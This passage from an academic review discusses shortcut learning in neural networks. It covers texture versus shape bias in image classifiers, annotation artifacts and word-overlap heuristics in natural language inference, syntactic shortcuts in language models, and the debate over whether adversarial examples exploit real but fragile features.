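Burgert and colleagues also found flaws in the test. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spread the texture across the background, which gave the networks more evidence for the texture category than for the shape category. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons of objects, which may have biased them towards shape.

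Their own experiment used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories, and they weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares. A six-by-six grid also broke up the local shape of parts such as an ear or a wheel. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and to remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

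| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Losing local shape did by far the most damage. ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some classes, including zebras, corn and spiders' webs. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape cues were disrupted, so the network's design does not fix how much it relies on them.

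Removing one cue at a time can make a network seem to rely on that cue less than it does, because the network may use another cue instead, as the imaginary network above does. Burgert and colleagues therefore also removed cues in pairs. Networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and almost failed with only colour.

Shuffling squares also creates a grid of false edges across the picture. When the researchers laid an eight by eight grid over unshuffled photographs, ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy, compared with 6.9% when they shuffled the squares. The lines alone, which also interrupt some of the object's own contours, can thus produce about half of the loss. The rest is still large, but the 27.6% in the table probably exaggerates how much the network depends on local shape.

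The table also supports part of the older claim. Geirhos and colleagues had contrasted texture with *overall* shape, and the basic ResNet-50 lost a little more from smoothed texture than from disrupted overall shape. Their definition of texture allowed for small shapes within a pattern, like the individual bottles in a row, which Burgert and colleagues would count as local shape. So the two groups disagree partly about what to call the same local details.

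Burgert and colleagues next trained the same network design on other kinds of images, using five datasets of each kind. Local shape mattered most for ordinary photographs. For medical images, removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the datasets, but not on the chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture more than the others did, perhaps because many of the classes in those datasets, such as fields and residential areas, look like repeated patterns from above.

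### Replies to the revision

Several groups have since questioned both experiments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often cannot tell what the 2018 images contain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes in those images but only 0.29 for the textures. CNNs choosing from all the ImageNet labels named the shape correctly only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time.

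The usual score does not show this, because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures and a measure based on how high a network ranks the right label. On this test, ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the categories to balance recognisable shapes and textures, which may have moved the result towards 0.5.

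Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that Burgert and colleagues never checked whether their ways of weakening shape and texture were equally destructive. If shuffling removes more of the information that separates a cat from a car than smoothing does, accuracy will fall further whatever the network relies on. They estimated this damage without using a neural network. For each set of images they computed simple measurements of local patterns, and from these a ratio, J: how far apart the categories lie, divided by how spread out the images within each category are. The damage done by an alteration is then

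damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images),

which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the images and shape by warping them. At equal levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. However, warping damages the parts of an object less than shuffling squares does, and four of the five networks already lost more from blurring in a preliminary test that did not equalize the damage. The choice of alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blurring also weakens edges, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from shape. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks and images they used.

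Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, defends a stronger form of the original claim, that the design of CNNs causes the bias. Kayyam trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, which they could do using either shape or texture. When Kayyam swapped the textures in the test images, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so they both preferred texture and relied on it more. But a simple network without any convolution and a vision transformer showed the same advantage for texture, so convolution alone is unlikely to explain the bias. The experiment also used only two shapes on tiny artificial images, which are very different from the images in ImageNet.

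The accompanying paper, *Position*, argues that apparent evidence for shape usually reflects sensitivity to local fragments of an object, not to how the whole fits together. Burgert and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their networks needed local shape. Alvarez and co-authors (2024) tested 92 models and found low to modest sensitivity to the arrangement of an object's parts. The evidence therefore supports the claim that CNNs trained in the older way depend heavily on local detail, which is weaker than the famous claim. How much of that detail is texture is still unsettled, and the answer varies with the test.

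Researchers still repeat the famous version of the claim. A year after the revision appeared, *The Shape of Events* (2026) described the texture bias of CNNs as widely recognised. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026) called the bias inherent and proposed a new network design to correct it. They reported a texture bias of 55.11% for an ordinary ResNet-50, well below the 77.9% in the original experiment.

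This affects any attempt to estimate the failure rate from well-known examples. A list of such examples made before 2025 would almost certainly have included texture bias and counted it against a whole family of networks, even though the size of the effect came partly from the test's textured backgrounds and hard-to-recognise images. Errors like this distort an estimate based on famous cases, in addition to any bias in which cases become famous.

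### Is texture a spurious cue for an elephant?

Even a perfect measurement of how much a classifier relies on texture would not settle whether that reliance is a failure. When Geirhos and colleagues showed ResNet-50 a close-up of elephant skin, it classified the image as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. This is a good classification, because wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant and can help to distinguish it from other large animals. If a unit responded to this skin, crowd workers in the census of ImageNet features would presumably have marked it as core, because the skin lies on the main object.

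Whether texture is spurious depends on what the label means. If "elephant" means anything with the form of an elephant, a bronze statue qualifies, and a classifier that relies on skin texture will miss it. If it means a living animal, the statue does not qualify, and texture is the better guide. For an aerial photograph labelled "farmland", the label mostly refers to the pattern on the ground. The cat with elephant skin has no correct label, because no such animal exists and nobody has had to decide what to call one, so we can say the network got it wrong only after deciding that shape defines the category.

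A feature that responds to elephant skin usually fits the second of the three outcomes for a predictive feature, in which it tracks a real property other than the named one. It would respond just as strongly to a piece of hide on a wall, so it does not track elephants. A texture feature for farmland is closer to the first outcome, because the texture is nearly the named property. Neither feature is a processing artifact, the third outcome, because the wrinkles and furrows exist whether or not a network processes the picture.

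## Word cues in language inference and other text tasks

Spurious cues are harder to identify in a text than in a photograph, because words and their arrangement carry both the cues and the meaning that determines the right answer. Researchers have found many shortcuts in text classifiers, but they disagree about which cues are spurious.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows. Suppose the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that there are at least three people on a loading dock is labeled "entailment" because it must be true. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is labeled "neutral" because it may or may not be true. The hypothesis that she is not taking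 money for her sticks is labeled "contradiction".

### Clues in the hypothesis

This example comes from SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, even though the right label is supposed to depend on the premise too. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from many kinds of speech and writing, the classifier got about 53% right, compared with 35% for the most common label.

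The workers had habits for each type of hypothesis. To contradict a caption, they often used a negation such as "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most other activities. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". For an entailed one, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose example rewrote two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be longer than entailed ones.

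Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts, meaning regularities that people's writing or labelling habits leave in a dataset. The patterns reflect facts about the workers, such as their fondness for "nobody", so they are not processing artifacts despite the name.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with the largest gain on SNLI, and no better on the other four. On one dataset, which a program had converted from another task, it reached 86.6% without the premise, while the best published result was 80.6%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could often label hypotheses written by language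 models without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so hypotheses from different models may contain similar cues.

These results show that the clues exist, but a network given both sentences might not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had classified correctly, and hard ones, which it had misclassified. The best of three full inference systems scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. But a system that relied only on the same clues would have got almost all the hard examples wrong, so this one must also have learned a good deal from the premises.

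Cues can also enter a dataset through the choice of texts. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) studied a collection of Urdu news in which the fake articles averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, because the real ones were mostly brief dispatches. A network trained on this collection did well on other articles from it, but classified 99.7% of the articles in a second collection as fake. Half of the articles in the second collection were fake, and both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 words. The two collections also covered different topics, but a network trained on the second did reasonably well on the first, so the difference in topics is unlikely to explain the failure.

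### Word overlap and HANS

The best-known test for shortcuts in language inference is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built to expose three faulty rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would then entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
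- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

These rules usually give the right answer in MultiNLI, so a network trained on it can learn them. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs in its training set that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They used sentence templates to generate 30,000 new pairs, half of which the rules get wrong.

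They tested four systems, including BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained further on MultiNLI. BERT got 84% right on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, it recognised at least 95% of the entailed hypotheses for each rule. When the hypothesis did not follow, it was right only 16% of the time for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents, although guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they were probably not using these rules.

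BERT misclassified every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", although earlier tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blamed the training data, which did not make clear how this distinction bears on inference. The Waterbirds networks similarly could recognise the birds but classified them by the background.

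Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to nearly 100% without lowering its accuracy on MultiNLI. But these pairs came from the same templates as the test. When the researchers left some templates out of the training data, BERT did well on some of the missing types and failed completely on others.

HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared models' accuracy on HANS with their accuracy on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, RoBERTa-large, a larger successor to BERT, was right 93.6% of the time on the MultiNLI pairs and 56.2% on HANS. BERT was right 82.5% of the time on the MultiNLI pairs and 12.9% on HANS. HANS uses constructions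 that are rare in MultiNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

But the MultiNLI pairs may be too easy. Of the 261 training pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A network could label many of these pairs correctly by relying on the negation, which would be another shortcut.

### Which correlations are spurious?

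Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the broadest answer in *Competency Problems*, arguing that when a task requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it also occurs in negated and sarcastic sentences. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but argue that a dataset meant to test understanding should contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews.

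They use a simple model to show how people's habits upset this balance. Suppose someone draws reviews from a perfectly balanced collection. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", they throw it back with probability r and draw again. Among the reviews they keep that contain "amazing", the share that are positive is

share positive = 1 / (2 − r),

which is one half if they never throw a review back and 1 if they always do. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not correct the imbalance, but it does make small imbalances easier to detect.

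To detect them, Gardner and colleagues compare the share p̂ of a word's appearances that have a given label with the share p₀ expected by chance, where n is the number of appearances:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is one third. At the paper's strict threshold, a word that appears 100 times counts as an artifact if about 57% of its appearances have the same label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. Even the words "for", "to" and "near" count as artifacts.

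They also tried to measure whether such words affect a trained network, by giving it a single word as one sentence and leaving the other empty. In a network trained on SNLI, strongly correlated words raised the probability of their label by about 8 to 15 percentage points more than weakly correlated ones did. But these inputs are very unlike real sentence pairs, so the effect on ordinary examples could be quite different.

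Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this criterion treats very different words alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not, so only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense. Balancing the data does not remove this difference. Eisenstein describes a toy language in which half the positive sentences and half the negative ones contain a negation. Neither the negation nor an adjective like "delicious" predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one can reverse it.

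Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using two probabilities. A cue's probability of necessity is the chance that replacing it would change the label, in examples that have both the cue and the label. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it would produce the label, in examples that have neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" often scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency. If the premise describes a sum growing over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it only because of "not". Adding "not" to another hypothesis may not create a contradiction.

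Both cues are spurious under their definition because neither is sufficient, but they want networks to ignore only the irrelevant ones. They think that many cues studied in language tasks, including word overlap, are necessary but not sufficient. Even an ideal reader has to use these cues together with the rest of the text. When they removed such cues from a network's internal representation, its performance fell significantly.

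By the definition used for photographs, "not" is a core feature. But crowd workers often negated captions, which made the word a better predictor of contradiction than it would otherwise be. A network can therefore give the word too much weight, even though using it is legitimate. Almost every common word may count as spurious under Gardner and colleagues' criterion, but far fewer words are irrelevant to the label.

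A word like "stole" would cause the same problem in a dataset of moral judgments. It predicts the label "wrong" and often helps make that label correct, but it also appears in harmless phrases such as "stole a glance".

### From correlation to reliance

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, test separately whether a cue predicts the label in a dataset and whether a network relies on it causally. They let a language model suggest the cues. They applied parts of the method to toxic comments and to people's preferences between chatbot answers as well, but the inference results are the most useful here. For MultiNLI they proceeded as follows:

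1. GPT-4o read batches of training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after the researchers had repaired faulty code and removed duplicates.
2. The researchers checked which patterns went with a label more often than chance, and repeated the check on examples they had set aside. They kept ten, chosen for the strength of the correlation, how common the pattern was and how precisely it predicted the label.
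3. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern had gone, and a second language model checked the label.
4. They measured how much the network's probability for the associated label fell. A network counted as relying on the cue if the average fall was more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

The table shows the results for BERT and RoBERTa. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

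| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Fall for BERT (points) | Examples | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
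| "Never", "none" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
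| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each network. A strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a network uses it, but the last cue, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as proof, is a poor example because BERT may well use it. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the cues that BERT was judged to use. The drop was not statistically significant because there were only 27 examples, which the researchers calculate gave the test only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. Almost every pair that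 fits this cue also fits the one above it, which BERT relied on.

The cue that combines "there" or "is" with "no" or "none" had almost no effect on RoBERTa in a test of 78 examples, despite an odds ratio above 5.

The totals also depend on how the cues are grouped. Three of the ten measure word overlap, six involve negations or absolute words, and one measures length. If each group counts as a single cue, both networks relied on all three. The edits also often removed several cues at once, so the fall in probability for each cue is at best an upper limit on that cue's own effect.

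Rewriting a hypothesis so that it shares fewer words with the premise usually also makes the inference harder, and that alone might make a network less confident. RoBERTa's results on HANS suggest that this matters. The test counted RoBERTa as relying on all three overlap cues, yet on lexical overlap examples where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, it was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for BERT. It scored only 30.2% on the equivalent subsequence examples and 40.7% on the constituent ones, so it had not avoided these shortcuts altogether.

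### Why no sentiment words counted

The same method gave a very different result for sentiment. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews in two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. In each, they found ten cues, mostly words of praise or criticism such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Their odds ratios averaged about 5. There were enough examples to test five cues in SST-2 and eight in IMDB, and BERT did not rely on any of them by the method's standard. Removing a cue lowered the probability of its label by an average of 0.26 points in SST-2 and 0.67 in IMDB.

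The researchers say they expected this, because a sentiment task measures words of praise and criticism, while overlap and negation are logically independent of the inference label. The second claim is doubtful, because contradictions often depend on the word "not". The first is a good reason not to call "superb" a shortcut, but it does not explain why removing the word had no effect, since a network that judges sentiment properly ought to use such words.

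The more likely explanation is that the edits had to preserve the label. A positive review had to stay positive without "superb", so the rest of the text still had to express praise. IMDB reviews average 231 words or word fragments, which is long enough to include plenty of other praise. Even the predictions of a network that only counted words of praise and criticism would hardly have changed.

In an appendix, Ravuru and Srivastava give another explanation, that models have "learned to ignore" these correlations, but one of their own experiments makes this hard to believe. When they erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB cues from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 72.22%. The erasure probably removed other information about sentiment too, but accuracy should have fallen much less if BERT had been ignoring these words.

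A better test would make changes that can alter the label, such as replacing "superb" with "dreadful" throughout a review, and check whether the prediction changes too. Until someone runs such a test, we can learn little from the thirteen null results about how BERT uses these words. They don't show that the thirteen features track the right property, because the method tests whether a network relies on a cue, and a network can rely on good cues as well as bad ones.

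### Sentence patterns in larger models

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a subtler shortcut in the language models that people use as chatbots, which are far larger than BERT and RoBERTa. If questions about places tend to have the same grammatical pattern, a model might learn to answer any sentence with that pattern by naming a place. In their main example, the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", and a model still answers "France".

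In their main experiment, they trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements of fact. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, had its own pattern of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual pattern (in-domain) or one from another subject area (cross-domain). The table gives the share of answers the largest model got right.

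| Wording | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The question about Paris is an example of random words in the same pattern, and the model rarely gave the expected answer to such questions. The smaller models did little better, with in-domain scores of 0.22 and 0.24. The antonyms are stronger evidence, because the model gave the usual answer just as often when the wording meant the opposite but kept the usual pattern.

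However, the training data made the pattern unusually important. Shaib and colleagues worded every statement neutrally, roughly as "X has an association with Y", to avoid giving away the subject area. This left the pattern as the main clue to which type of fact the model should supply, and unsurprisingly the model used it. The experiment shows that language models can learn to link patterns with subject areas, but not how often they do so from ordinary text.

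Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models as released, using prompts from a public training dataset. On a tweet sentiment task with synonyms in the prompts, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

The way they sorted the prompts probably exaggerates these gaps. For each tweet, they counted a prompt as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as cross-domain if it had not. A model that failed on the original prompt, for whatever reason, is likely to do worse on a reworded one. OLMo-2-7B also does not meet their criterion for this shortcut, which requires high in-domain scores even when the prompt no longer makes sense. Its in-domain score fell to 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words. They call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative because they could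 not confirm that either model had been trained on the dataset.

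## Imperceptible image patterns that generalize

Researchers could usually name the cues described so far, such as a hospital, a bird feeder or a negation. Image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see or describe but that help predict the right label on new photographs. It is still unclear whether these patterns correspond to anything outside the network.

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network misclassify them. The change is often too small for people to notice. Buckner describes a well-known case in which a network recognised a panda in a photograph but, after a faint change to the pixels, labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. An image altered to fool one network often fools others with different designs and training images, and they often give it the same wrong label. Researchers at first suspected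 that such mistakes came from noise, meaning chance regularities in one network's training images, but that would not explain why the same image fools other networks.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these attacks work by changing features that really do predict the label. Their definitions assume a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

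E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over the images and labels that can occur. A useful feature therefore tends to be high when the label is +1 and low when it is −1. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if it still goes with the label after the worst change that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ is a change to the pixels within some small limit.

Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.3, but an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust, and an attack can make it indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

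### Two experiments with altered training images

To find out whether fragile features are enough to classify photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, they chose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, for instance, every cat might become a deer.
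3. They altered the pixels slightly until the network assigned the image to the new class.
4. They labelled the altered image with the new class. A person would still see a cat, but the label would say "deer".
5. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly when its training images had been relabelled at random, and 43.7% when they had been relabelled by the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and a network trained on the original images scored 95.3%. On a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups, the corresponding scores were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%. The CIFAR-10 scores are easier to judge because the nine ImageNet groups are very uneven, with dogs accounting for 118 of their 203 classes.

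The 43.7% result is lower but more impressive. When the new labels are random, a picture's visible content is almost no help in predicting its label, but the alterations may still add a slight visible hint of the new class. Under the fixed rule, the visible content is misleading. A network that learned to label everything that looks like a cat as a deer would do perfectly in training and get every cat in the test wrong.

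The second experiment removed the fragile features instead:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained a robust network by adversarial training, which discourages a network from using fragile features.
2. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last layer before the output responded to it much as it did to the first image.
3. They gave the result the first image's label. Features that the robust network did not use should then be unrelated to the label, because they came from the random image.
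4. They trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

As a control, they rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Unaltered test images | Small attack | Attack twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
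| Images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt with the robust network produced a fairly robust network, so the weakness comes at least partly from the images and not only from the way networks learn. The same network did about 10 points worse than usual on unaltered images. Most of that loss probably came from the rebuilding rather than from the missing fragile features, because the control lost nearly 8 points with its fragile features intact.

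The rebuilding also seems to have left some fragile features in the images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Accuracy under one attack was 61.6% with adversarial training but 2.0% with training on rebuilt images. Their own measure of fragile features, described below, indicated that the rebuilt images still contained some.

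### A third kind of pattern

The relabelling experiment is good evidence that fragile features are not noise, since they helped the second network classify photographs that neither network had seen. Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection that the second network may have been copying the first, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only fragile features could have passed the information to the second network. Their reply supports the claim that these features predict the label, but neither it nor the experiment shows that the features belong to cats and deer, because a network can compute very many quantities from the pixels of a photograph, and some may predict the label without measuring anything about the animal.

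Buckner's answer is that "signal or noise" leaves out artifacts, like the lens flare and the jagged migraine shape that predicted one German forest.

Buckner's third example, the Gibbs overshoot, comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps to a new level, the sum shoots past that level before settling. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower, but no finite number of them removes it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heart recording, it might help someone tell the phases of a heartbeat apart, but using its height to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause serious mistakes.

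Each of these artifacts has a cause outside the processing, or it would not predict anything. A useful feature can therefore "correspond to nothing" only in the sense that nothing in the scene has the property the feature seems to show. The forest contains flickering light but no jagged shape, and the heart does not produce the extra voltage.

Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern because people cannot see it. Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cells, while most people have three. A bird's plumage may look dull to us but vivid to a potential mate, and the contrasts the mate sees are real patterns in the feathers. A network's fragile features might be like the plumage or like the lens flare, and the network could be highly accurate in either case.

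### Grue and the three tests

This resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but only the second seems a sensible basis for predictions.

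We cannot rule out "grue" merely because its definition mentions a time. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to define green as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that the only advantage of "green" is that people have long used it successfully in predictions. W. V. Quine added that evolution shaped our sense of which things are similar, because noticing some properties helped our ancestors survive. But he expected mature sciences to outgrow that sense and keep whatever properties worked best. Buckner points out that this leaves open the possibility that science should use some features that only networks can detect.

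As in the emerald example, a feature that tracks cats and one that has only coincided with cats so far can do equally well on a held-out test.

To test whether a feature is an artifact, Buckner recommends finding out where it comes from, in addition to the two tests described earlier, comparing different methods and intervening. For example, early image generators produced faint checkerboards in their pictures. Researchers traced these to a setting in how the networks enlarged images, and could then predict and reduce them. All three tests could in principle apply to any predictive feature, including a moral one.

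An intervention would succeed if, for example, chemists could use a supposed pattern in a protein to control how the protein folds. This test appears only in the preprint, where Buckner worried that it might be too strict for some sciences. In the published version, Buckner replaced it with a broader list of things that make an explanation good, such as precision and fit with background theory.

### Where fragile features might come from

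In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built fragile features by hand for telling trucks from frogs. None of the basic patterns in the images was clearly both useful and fragile, but Goh found two ways to combine them into a feature that was. An "ensemble" adds up many faint patterns, each fragile and almost useless alone. A "containment" mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one.

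Buckner compares containments to "grue", because they are artificial mixtures that we could always replace with their useful part, and suggests treating them as unwanted artifacts. However, containments cannot explain the result of the fixed-rule experiment. As Ilyas and colleagues replied to Goh, if the network had relied on containments, the attack would have changed only their useless part. The useful part would have stayed tied to the wrong label, so the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

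Ensembles of faint patterns remain possible and are harder to classify. Each pattern is a regularity in the photographs, but together the patterns may not match any single thing a person would think to name. Buckner would keep ensembles in science, though he mistakenly describes them as robust.

A more reassuring explanation is that fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call these features "entangled" with robust ones. They trained a network on randomly relabelled images, so that it should learn only fragile features, and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network should have performed at chance.

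On CIFAR-10, the classifier got 21% to 24% of the rebuilt images right, about twice what guessing would give, with the score depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild them. When the training images were relabelled by a fixed rule, it got only 11% to 14% right, though even this is notable because the visible content had been misleading in training. If the explanation is right, these features track parts of the animal, and many would count as core features. But the test depends on the rebuilt images containing no fragile features, and Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of rebuilding leaves some behind, which the classifier may have been using.

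In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) also locate the source in the data. They report that images vary slightly in some directions that help ordinary classifiers but that robust ones cannot use.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, whose small effects on one target feature add up to a large effect.

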